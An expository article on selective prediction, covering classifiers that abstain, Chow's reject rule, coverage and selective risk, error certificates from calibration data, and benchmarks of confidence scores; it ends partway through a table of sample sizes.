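# Selective prediction: error guarantees for models that may abstain

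## What a predictor with the option to abstain promises

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when it does little better than guess. A selective predictor abstains on some inputs, in the hope that the answers it does give are right more often. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applications by machine. A wrong score loses the bank money or unjustly denies someone credit, so the bank may prefer a model that leaves doubtful applications to a human banker or to a slower, more expensive model. Whatever happens to an input after the model abstains is called the fallback. With enough labelled data, it is possible to prove, under stated assumptions, an upper limit on how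 often the model's answers are wrong when it does not abstain.

Selective prediction began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to deal with worn type and noisy equipment. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the tradeoff between the error rate and the rejection rate. Statisticians returned to the subject in a series of papers starting in 2006, which are listed in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and analysed the case where some available rule classifies every input correctly. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the analysis beyond that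 case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the guarantees to deep networks. Pugnana and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best.

### Coverage, selective risk and joint error

A selective classifier consists of a predictor *f* and a selection function *g*, which equals 1 when the model answers an input and 0 when it abstains. Usually *g* compares a confidence score for each prediction with a threshold, and the model answers when the score reaches the threshold. For a neural network, a common score is the largest of the class weights that its last layer outputs. These weights are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but the method does not need them to be probabilities because Geifman and El-Yaniv use the score only to rank inputs. Their bound stays valid even if the ranking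 is poor, though it may then be far from the error rate that the user asked for.

Write *X* for an input and *Y* for its correct class. Three quantities describe the pair:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(g(X)=1)$$

$$\text{joint error} = \Pr(g(X)=1 \text{ and } f(X)\neq Y)$$

$$\text{selective risk} = \Pr(f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1) = \frac{\text{joint error}}{\text{coverage}}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Joint error is the share of all inputs that the model answers and gets wrong. Selective risk is the share of answered inputs that the model gets wrong.

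Suppose a machine reads four equally common kinds of printed characters: crisp, faded, smudged and damaged. It misreads 1% of the crisp ones, 5% of the faded, 20% of the smudged and 40% of the damaged, and its confidence score ranks the four groups in that order, from highest to lowest. If the machine answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it answer for one group after another, starting with the crisp characters.

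| Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint error | Wrong answers per 10,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisp | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Crisp, faded | 50% | 3% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Crisp, faded, smudged | 75% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 650 |
| All four | 100% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 1,650 |

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know the selective risk. Joint error can mislead them because it falls whenever the model answers less, even if the model abstains at random. If the machine accepts all four groups but skips nine characters in ten at random, its joint error drops from 16.5% to 1.65%, but each answer it gives is still just as likely to be wrong.

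Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call joint error "generalized risk" and recommend it for comparing methods over all thresholds at once, because it measures silent failures as a share of all the cases the system processes. They argue that the usual practice of averaging selective risk over thresholds gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. Averaging generalized risk instead changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. They still recommend selective risk for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted.

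Some papers have also confused the two in their guarantees. Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. (Its literature calls this probability "coverage" too; "set coverage" avoids the confusion.) With only two classes, a set can hold both, one or neither, and a natural rule is to answer when it holds one and abstain otherwise. The error rate of these answers need not be the remaining 5%, because a set that holds both classes is never wrong, so all the errors come from the other sets. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) computes the correct rate by subtracting the share of empty sets from the overall error rate and dividing the result by the share of one-class sets. If no sets are empty and 40% hold a single class, the error rate of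 the answers is 12.5%. The paper also reports that earlier work on such one-class answers used conflicting formulas, none of them correct for its own setting, although the best came close when the calibration set was large.

### What a certificate guarantees

The table lists the four error rates as if they were known. In practice, a team has to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. To apply these estimates to future inputs, the standard proofs assume that the calibration examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The team does not need to know this distribution, but it must stay the same. If the printer changes its ink after calibration, the result is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or labels met in use and those in the calibration set, and the proofs no longer apply. Covariate shift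 is the special case in which only the frequencies of inputs change.

Even with a fixed drum, the team can get an unlucky calibration set. Suppose it holds 50 crisp, 50 faded and 50 smudged characters. On average the machine misreads ten of the smudged ones, but about one time in twenty it misreads five or fewer. A team that found one error among the crisp characters, two among the faded and five among the smudged would compute 8 errors in 150, or 5.3%. It might then conclude that all three groups together fit under a ceiling of 6%, when their true selective risk is 8.7%.

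This is why a guarantee of this kind carries two numbers. The target risk *r\** is the promised ceiling on selective risk. The failure probability δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the promise false. A certificate is a statement, proved under stated assumptions, that

$$\Pr(\text{selective risk} \le r^*) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set; the computation leaves a margin for bad luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that erred on about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. They used some 5,000 labelled images for calibration and set the target risk at 1% and the failure probability at 0.001. On images held back for testing, the resulting classifier answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

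δ applies to calibration sets, though it is easy to misread as a second error rate for answers. If a thousand teams each drew their own set and repeated the procedure, on average at most one would end up with a selective risk above 1%. That team could not tell from its certificate that its risk was too high, and the certificate doesn't limit how far above 1% the risk could be.

Some guarantees are weaker and hold only on average over calibration sets. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) examines this problem for prediction intervals. An average guarantee can be true even when the dataset a practitioner drew yields intervals that miss far too often. The same problem arises for language models in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). Wang, Ye and colleagues divide the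 expected number of accepted errors by the expected number of acceptances. Both expectations average over calibration sets as well as future questions, and they state that controlling this ratio does not imply a guarantee for each individual threshold.

Neither kind of guarantee limits the chance of error on any particular answer. Suppose the machine answers crisp, faded and smudged characters under a true certificate with a 9% error ceiling. It still has a 20% chance of misreading each smudged character, but its lower error rate on crisp ones brings the average down. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for no patient under 25, if they are right for enough older patients.

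Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient. Barber and colleagues recount proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, prediction intervals with such a guarantee must be uselessly wide wherever inputs vary continuously. They also tried a compromise, 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, and proved that it is hardly better than requiring 99.5% coverage for the whole population. A team that knows in advance which groups matter can certify each one separately, but needs enough labelled examples of each.

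### A price, a ceiling or a floor

Someone still has to choose the threshold. The literature contains three formulations of this choice, and the character reader illustrates how they differ.

The first assigns a penalty to abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, and the goal is the lowest average penalty. Under a rule that goes back to Chow, the machine should answer whenever its chance of error is below the abstention penalty, here 10%, so it answers the crisp and faded characters. Its total penalty is then 6.5 per hundred characters, compared with 16.5 for answering everything and 10 for answering nothing.

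The price of an abstention is often hard to set, though. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and abstentions may be measured in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine pricing the moment when an autopilot hands the car back to its driver. The second formulation therefore replaces the price with a ceiling on selective risk, and the goal is the highest coverage within it. This is the problem that certificates address. Answering only the crisp and faded characters gives a selective risk of 3%. With a ceiling of 5%, the best solution also answers about 27% of the smudged characters, picked at random, which raises selective risk to exactly 5% and coverage to 57%. This result is slightly uncomfortable because a 5% ceiling permits answers that are wrong one time in five, which a price of 0.1 would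 rule out.

The third formulation sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. It suits an office whose reviewers can handle a limited number of abstentions a day, the kind of bottleneck that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes. With a minimum coverage of 75%, the character reader has a selective risk of 8.7%. Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal definition of this version in the literature, but Chow had already considered minimising the joint error rate for a given rejection rate in 1957. The two problems are equivalent when coverage is fixed, because joint error and selective risk then differ only by a constant factor.

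Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The model answers when the probability of error, given the input, is below a threshold and abstains when it is above, choosing at random if necessary for inputs exactly at the threshold. Only the value of the threshold differs between the formulations.

A model can meet any ceiling on selective risk by always abstaining, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out for a ceiling of zero. Strictly speaking, selective risk at zero coverage is zero divided by zero, and Franc and colleagues define it only for non-zero coverage, but a model that never answers makes no errors. Requiring maximal coverage rules out this solution only if some threshold that lets the model answer some inputs also meets the ceiling. A certified error rate is therefore of little use without the coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for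 Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies an upper bound on selective risk and lower bounds on coverage and the net value of deployment, with a single failure probability for all three. If no threshold meets both the risk ceiling and the coverage floor, the procedure returns "infeasible".

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class in some region, as when a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8. More training data may not help there, because the smudge has removed the detail that distinguishes the two digits. More data also doesn't help when the model family is too simple to represent the true boundary between classes. Novelty rejection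 applies to an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a Greek letter given to a model trained only on digits. Such inputs can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the world, or adversaries who craft them to mislead the model.

Ambiguity and novelty require different detectors. A filter that compares each input with the training data, without consulting the predictor, can catch novelty but typically not ambiguity, which shows up in the predictor's output. A confidence threshold can catch ambiguity but may miss novelty, because the digit reader's ten class weights must sum to one even when the input is a Greek letter, so one of them may be high. *Topics in Selective Prediction* (Pugnana, 2024) accordingly classes selective prediction as a form of ambiguity rejection. In two-class conformal prediction, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish the two cases by interpreting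 a prediction set with both classes as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty.

Language models have a further reason to abstain, because some questions have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) scores answerability separately from the likely correctness of the answer, and lets the model respond only when both scores clear their thresholds. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, the answerability score alone could not certify any limit on wrong answers below 31%.

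A certificate also accounts for errors on ambiguous inputs better than for errors on unfamiliar ones. Ambiguous inputs appear in the calibration set about as often as they will in use, so the bound includes the model's errors on them. Unfamiliar inputs are rare in the training data, and also in the calibration set if it comes from the same source. The bound then includes almost none of the model's errors on them, and it holds only as long as they remain equally rare in use.

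## Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if it has the true probability of each class for every input. Real classifiers have only estimates of these probabilities, and most later work deals with that difference. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both of Chow's papers.

### Deriving the rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention *c*. Write *p_k(x)* for the probability that the correct class of input *x* is *k*, and *m(x)* for the largest of these probabilities. If the machine answers *k*, its expected cost is 1 − *p_k(x)*. Its best answer is therefore the likeliest class, with an expected cost of 1 − *m(x)*. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the correct class turns out to be, so the machine should abstain exactly when

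$$m(x) < 1 - c.$$

If the two costs are equal, either choice is optimal. The machine's decision on one input does not restrict its decision on any other, so a rule that minimises the expected cost on each input also minimises the average cost over all inputs.

Chow allowed for other costs too. If a correct answer costs *W_c*, a rejection *W_r* and an error *W_e*, the threshold on the chance of error is

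$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Suppose an office spends 1 cent on filing a correctly read form, 6 cents on having a clerk read it, and 51 cents on repairing a mistake. Then *t* is (6 − 1)/(51 − 1), or 0.1. The formula assumes that all errors cost the same, which is false for a bank that loses more on a bad loan than on refusing a good one. Franc and colleagues give a general form of the rule, in which the model finds the answer with the lowest expected cost and abstains if that cost is higher than the cost of abstaining.

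The model should never abstain when the penalty for abstaining, *c*, is above 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*K*, and the most likely class is wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/*K*. Once *c* reaches that value, the expected penalty for guessing is never greater than the penalty for abstaining. The limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for the ten digits.

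The character reader has error rates of 1% on crisp characters, 5% on faded ones, 20% on smudged ones and 40% on damaged ones, so when *c* = 0.1 it answers only the crisp and faded ones. Its total loss per character is 0.065, of which 0.015 is joint error and 0.05 comes from rejecting half of the inputs.

### What each rejection buys

Write *R(t)* for the share of inputs that the machine rejects at threshold *t*, and *E(t)* for its joint error. Lower the threshold slightly, from *t* to *t* − Δ*t*. The machine now rejects some inputs that it used to answer, and each of them had a chance of error between *t* − Δ*t* and *t*. If they make up a share Δ*R* of all inputs, joint error falls by at least (*t* − Δ*t*)Δ*R* and at most *t*Δ*R*. As the step shrinks, the two bounds meet:

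$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

In other words, joint error rises by *t* for each unit of rejection that the machine gives up at threshold *t*. Adding up all the steps from zero gives Chow's main result,

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s),$$

where the minus sign appears because *R* falls as the threshold rises.

The character reader rejects everything when the threshold is below 0.01. Its rejection rate then drops by 0.25 at each of the thresholds 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, as one group after another becomes acceptable. Each drop adds its size times its threshold to the joint error. At *t* = 0.1, the joint error is therefore 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.015, as found above. Chow also proved that the lowest achievable cost at a rejection price of *t* is the area under the rejection curve from 0 to *t*. For *t* = 0.1, that area is 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, again 0.065.

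The relation also implies diminishing returns. Chow illustrated this with two equally common classes that differ in a single measurement, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. If the means are two standard deviations apart, a machine that must always answer errs on 15.9% of inputs. The best rule rejects inputs in a band around the midpoint between the means. At *t* = 0.2, Chow's formulas give a rejection rate of 33% and a joint error of 4.5%. The machine therefore rejects about three inputs for each error it avoids, and would have classified two of those three correctly. Lowering *t* to 0.1 rejects another 19% of inputs but removes only 2.7 points of error, or about seven rejections for each error avoided.

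Chow's integral gives the error rate from thresholds and rejection rates, without labels. Chow considered this practical because people had to inspect the output to find errors, whereas a machine could count its own rejections. The result is accurate only if the machine's probabilities are. An overconfident machine rejects too little at every threshold, so the error rate computed from its rejections is too low. Chow also proposed comparing the tradeoff computed from an assumed model of the data with the tradeoff measured on labelled examples, since a mismatch shows that the assumptions are wrong. Certificates avoid relying on the probabilities by counting errors on labelled data.

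The same relation determines the shape of the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Write φ for coverage, which is 1 − *R*, and *r* for selective risk, which is *E*/φ. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dr}{d\varphi} = \frac{t - r}{\varphi}.$$

The threshold *t* is the chance of error on the last inputs admitted, and the selective risk *r* is the average chance of error over all inputs admitted so far. Chow's rule admits inputs in order of increasing risk, so *t* is never below *r*, and the curve never falls as coverage grows. At 75% coverage, for example, the character reader has a selective risk of 8.7% and a threshold of 20%. If a measured curve falls by more than sampling noise can explain, the classifier is making too many mistakes on the inputs where its confidence is highest.

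### Ceilings and floors lead to the same rule

A ceiling on selective risk seems to be harder to handle than a fixed penalty for abstaining, because whether the machine can answer one input depends on which others it answers. Suppose the character reader has a ceiling of 5%. Crisp characters make up a quarter of all inputs and have an error rate 4 points below the ceiling, so answering them leaves 0.25 × 4 = 1 point of slack. Faded characters are exactly at the ceiling, so answering them doesn't change the slack. Smudged characters are 15 points above it, so the machine can answer smudged characters amounting to 1/15 of all inputs. This gives the 27% of that group and the 57% coverage mentioned earlier.

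The machine has to choose among those smudged characters at random, because they all have the same chance of error. A plain threshold would accept either the whole group, giving a selective risk of 8.7%, or none of it, giving 3%. Chow met the same difficulty in an example where two classes overlap evenly, so that every input in the overlap has a one-in-three chance of error. Without randomisation, the machine can reject three-eighths of all inputs and make no errors, or reject nothing and err on one-eighth. Randomising within the overlap gives every combination of rejection and error rates in between. If the chance of error varies continuously from input to input, hardly any inputs lie exactly at the threshold, so randomisation is unnecessary.

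Franc and colleagues proved that the three formulations share one form of optimal rule, and a swapping argument shows why. Suppose a machine answers some inputs that have a 30% chance of error and rejects an equal number that have a 10% chance. If it swaps them, its coverage stays the same and it makes fewer errors. An optimal rule therefore never answers a riskier input while rejecting a safer one. This means it answers every input whose chance of error is below some threshold and rejects every input above it. The designer still has to choose the threshold and what share of the inputs exactly at the threshold to answer.

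| What the user sets | Threshold on the chance of error | Share answered at the threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of 0.1 | 10% | no inputs there | 50% | 3% |
| Ceiling of 5% | 20% | 27% | 57% | 5% |
| Floor of 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 5.8% |

If abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the threshold equals that penalty, and the user can set it without knowing how common each kind of input is. If the user instead sets a maximum risk or a minimum coverage, the right threshold depends on the whole distribution, which Franc and colleagues note is hard to work with even in theory.

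The second part of their theorem matters more for real systems. The best predictor to combine with the rule always predicts the likeliest class or, more generally, the answer with the lowest expected cost. But a team usually has a trained network that falls short of this, and wants the best selection function for that network. Franc and colleagues showed that the rule keeps the same form, but uses the chance that the network's own answer is wrong instead of the chance that the likeliest class is wrong.

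### When the probabilities are only estimates

A trained network outputs class weights that may be far from the true probabilities. The simplest approach is to use these weights in Chow's rule anyway, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is then no longer optimal. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes and tests them on land images that combine data from several kinds of sensor. For example, suppose a digit reader is overconfident when it answers "8" but its confidence is accurate for all other answers. With a single threshold, it accepts eights that are riskier than the other digits it accepts. A higher threshold for eights alone corrects this.

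The harm done by wrong probabilities depends on whether the user has set a rejection penalty, an error ceiling or a coverage floor. Suppose the character reader reports a confidence of 99% for crisp characters, 98% for faded, 95% for smudged and 85% for damaged. With a penalty of 0.1 per rejection, Chow's rule tells it to answer whenever its confidence is at least 90%, so it answers the first three groups. Its joint error is 0.065 and its rejections add 0.025, for a total of 0.09, compared with 0.065 if it had used the true probabilities. Its risk-coverage curve is unaffected, because it still ranks the four groups in the right order. A team with an error ceiling or a coverage floor can therefore use labelled examples to find the right threshold, even though that threshold isn't a true probability.

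Franc and colleagues therefore call an uncertainty score "proper" if it ranks inputs by their true chance of error. They propose two ways to learn such a score from labelled examples. The first trains a model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. The second trains a model on pairs of inputs and penalizes it when the input with the higher loss gets the lower score.

Because the risk-coverage curve depends on how the scores rank the inputs, recalibration may not change it. A score is calibrated if, among inputs with a score of 80%, the classifier is right on 80%, and likewise for every other value. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores to bring them closer to this. If the adjustment keeps the inputs in the same order, the top half is the same set before and after, and so is the top tenth, so selective risk at each coverage stays the same. A perfectly calibrated score can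 even be useless for abstaining. The character reader is right 83.5% of the time overall, so if it reported 83.5% confidence for every character, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish crisp characters from damaged ones.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) applies this argument to the common recalibration methods. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few bins and gives every input in a bin the same score, which can make the curve worse because it discards the order within each bin. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the network's raw outputs before their conversion into weights) by a constant *T*, is a partial exception. With two classes it never changes the order of inputs, but with three or more it can. In one of the paper's examples, the logits are (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0,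 −0.1, −3) for another. At *T* = 1 the largest weights are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses, because the first input's two weaker classes gain more relative to its top class than the second input's close runner-up does. Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare, though they cite earlier work in which temperature scaling brought small improvements.

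### Confidence scores for image models

The ranking determines the risk-coverage curve, so the practical question is which score ranks inputs best. The simplest candidate is the largest class weight, called softmax response. An ensemble averages the softmax responses of several networks trained from different random starting points, so an input on which the networks disagree usually gets a lower score. Other methods train a second model to find the classifier's mistakes. ConfidNet, for example, predicts the weight that the classifier gives to the correct class. That weight would be a good score, but it can't be computed in use because the correct class is unknown.

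Some methods build abstention into training. Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" output, and probability placed on it earns partial credit at a rate fixed in advance. Self-adaptive training also adds an extra output. After an initial period, it mixes each label with the network's own predictions, so the network learns to put more probability on abstaining for examples where its predictions keep disagreeing with the label. SelectiveNet trains a separate output to decide which inputs to answer, with a penalty if coverage falls below a chosen target.

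Pugnana and colleagues tested all of these on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets in their 2024 benchmark. They set seven target coverages from 70% to 99% and divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the most common class, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The table gives averages for some of the best and worst methods, including the two that Franc and colleagues proposed.

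| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble, averaged softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| Predicted loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Pairwise ranking | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |

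The ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. Softmax response, which needs nothing beyond the trained network, almost matched the ensemble. With more than two classes, using the predicted-loss score to refuse almost a third of the inputs did not lower the error rate, so its ranking held almost no information about where the classifier was wrong. Franc and colleagues had reported better results for their pairwise method, which consistently beat common baselines in their own tests. One possible reason for the difference is that the benchmark set aside half of the training data to learn the score for both the pairwise and predicted-loss methods, which leaves a weaker classifier.

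The success of softmax response fits an earlier finding. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) argues that specialised methods had outperformed simpler ones because their training produced better classifiers, and that their selection mechanisms contributed little. On this view, a team could train a network with one of these methods, ignore its abstention output and rank inputs by softmax response. The benchmark included several such hybrids.

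A good average can also hide which inputs a model declines. Pugnana and colleagues looked at seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of answered inputs was less than half its overall share for 11 of the 18 methods. If 10% of loan applicants default, fewer than 5% of the applicants scored by such a model would be defaulters, and the remaining defaulters would go to the reviewers. Two methods designed for imbalanced classes kept the two shares roughly equal. Chow's rule with equal costs does not account for this imbalance because it counts all errors alike.

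### The distance from an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal curve to measure how much it could still improve, which a comparison between methods does not show. The ideal curve comes from a ranking that places every input the classifier gets right ahead of every input it gets wrong. If the classifier is right on a share *a* of all inputs, it makes no errors under this ranking until coverage reaches *a*, and at any higher coverage φ its accuracy on answered inputs is *a*/φ. The gap Δ(φ) is this ideal accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

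The ideal ranking is usually unattainable. The character reader is right on 83.5% of characters, so an ideal ranking would avoid all errors at 75% coverage. The reader's actual selective risk at that coverage is 8.7%, even though it ranks the four groups perfectly. To eliminate these errors, a score would have to identify the one in five smudged characters that the reader will misread, and no score can do that if the smudge has removed the distinguishing detail.

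So only part of a gap comes from poor ranking. Rabanser and Papernot define ranking error using two sets of inputs of the same size. The first contains the inputs the classifier accepts, and the second contains those it would accept if it ranked inputs by its true chance of being right on each. Ranking error is the classifier's accuracy on the second set minus its accuracy on the first. For the character reader it is zero. If the machine's score instead ranked damaged characters above smudged ones, at 75% coverage it would answer crisp, faded and damaged characters and get 15.3% of them wrong. Its ranking error would be 6.7 points.

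Rabanser and Papernot then bound the whole gap by a sum:

$$\Delta(\varphi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$$

The Bayes term is the error rate that the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because their classes are ambiguous. The approximation term measures how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one. Measuring the gap on *n* test examples adds a statistical term of order √(log(1/δ)/*n*) for random variation in the sample. The last term accounts for imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the inputs the classifier receives in use.

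The approximation term needs a correction. In the paper's formula for two classes, it is the average difference between the classifier's chance of being right and the probability of class 1. That difference is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, however unlikely class 1 is, so the bound can fail. The bound holds if the term is instead defined as the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. But the Bayes and approximation terms then add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the inequality would hold even without the ranking term. The sum is a useful list of causes, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes to the gap, so the experiments matter more here than the theorem.

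In their first experiments, Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, adding noise until the crescents overlapped lowered the accuracy at each coverage. Replacing a straight-line classifier with a small neural network brought the curve closer to the ideal. On photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a small one did. Accuracy was also lower on images that people had labelled inconsistently.

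*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) then tested recalibration and reported results for StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. The gap here is averaged over all coverages, and calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Score | Gap | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | Softmax response | 0.176 | 0.110 |
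| | After temperature scaling | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax response | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| | After temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | Softmax response | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| | After temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.020 | 0.015 |

The clearest result is for the small network, where temperature scaling reduced calibration error by more than three-quarters but did not change the gap. The ensemble reached the same calibration error with a smaller gap. Some of that improvement may not come from better ranking, because averaging five networks changes the answers as well as the scores. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap far more than any change of score did, which is consistent with the argument that better classifiers explain most of the progress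 in selective classification.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller test on language models, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, accuracy rose from 59.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 74.5% for the 12-billion-parameter one, and the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082. They also sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. They attribute the difference to noise that no model could remove. The evidence for this is weak because people and models also disagree about questions that are merely difficult, which a stronger model might answer correctly.

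A team can also check whether its ranking has room to improve. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts the mistakes better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information that the ranking doesn't use. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's advantage stayed flat during training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the advantage grew for softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On StanfordCars, the advantage grew little only for the ensemble. These results measure changes since the first pass through the training data, so an advantage that stayed flat was not necessarily zero.

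### Scores from a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They treat each input as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about it and that it is wrong. Let *p_c(x)* be the density of inputs the classifier gets right, and *p_w(x)* the density of inputs it gets wrong. By the lemma, among rules that reject the same share of correct answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers accepts an input only when the ratio *p_c(x)*/*p_w(x)* exceeds a threshold.

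This leads to the same ranking as Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})},$$

and the last fraction is the same for every input. For the character reader the ratio is about 19.6 for crisp characters, 3.8 for faded, 0.8 for smudged and 0.3 for damaged, in the same order as the chances of error. The likelihood ratio does not improve on the optimum, but it suggests other ways of estimating it.

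It also helps explain why simple scores work. Heng and Soh prove that softmax response is optimal if the largest softmax probability equals the true chance of being right on every input. This is stronger than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average over inputs with the same score. The margin between the two largest logits is also optimal if, in addition, the remaining classes have almost no probability. Temperature scaling multiplies every margin by the same factor, so it does not change their order. In Heng and Soh's tests, the margin generally did better than softmax response.

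Their new scores estimate the ratio from distances and do not need calibrated weights. Both scores use the network's internal features for the training examples, which are split into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Δ-KNN compares how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours in each group, and is higher when the correctly classified examples are closer. Δ-MDS fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group and compares the input's distance from the two. Δ-MDS is optimal if the features really follow such distributions. Δ-KNN does not need this assumption, but the proof that it is optimal requires both groups to grow without limit. That may be a problem for a network that fits its training data closely, because a network with 99.9% accuracy on 50,000 training images makes only 50 mistakes from which to measure distances.

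## Computing a bound on errors among accepted inputs

A good confidence score ranks the risky inputs last, but a team still has to use the calibration set to choose a threshold for accepting inputs and an error rate to promise. Computing the error bound is simple when the team fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration set. Most of the difficulty comes from using the same examples to choose the threshold as well.

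### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the model answers *n* of the calibration examples at a fixed threshold and gets *k* of them wrong. If its true selective risk is *r*, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, as if each answer were the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability *r*. A high *r* would rarely produce as few as *k* errors. The bound *b* is the value of *r* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

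$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The true risk then exceeds the bound for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv take this equation from a 1992 paper by Gascuel and Caraux and note that it gives the tightest possible bound in this setting. The unlucky team from earlier found 8 errors among 150 crisp, faded and smudged characters, an observed error rate of 5.3%. With δ = 0.05, the equation gives a bound of 9.4%, which is above the true selective risk of 8.7%.

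If the model makes no errors on the accepted examples, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, so

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)},$$

or roughly 3/*b* when δ = 0.05. The table gives the number of accepted examples a team needs at that δ. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2*n*) to the observed error rate, however low that rate is.

| Target risk | No errors | One error | No errors, Hoeffding |
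| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
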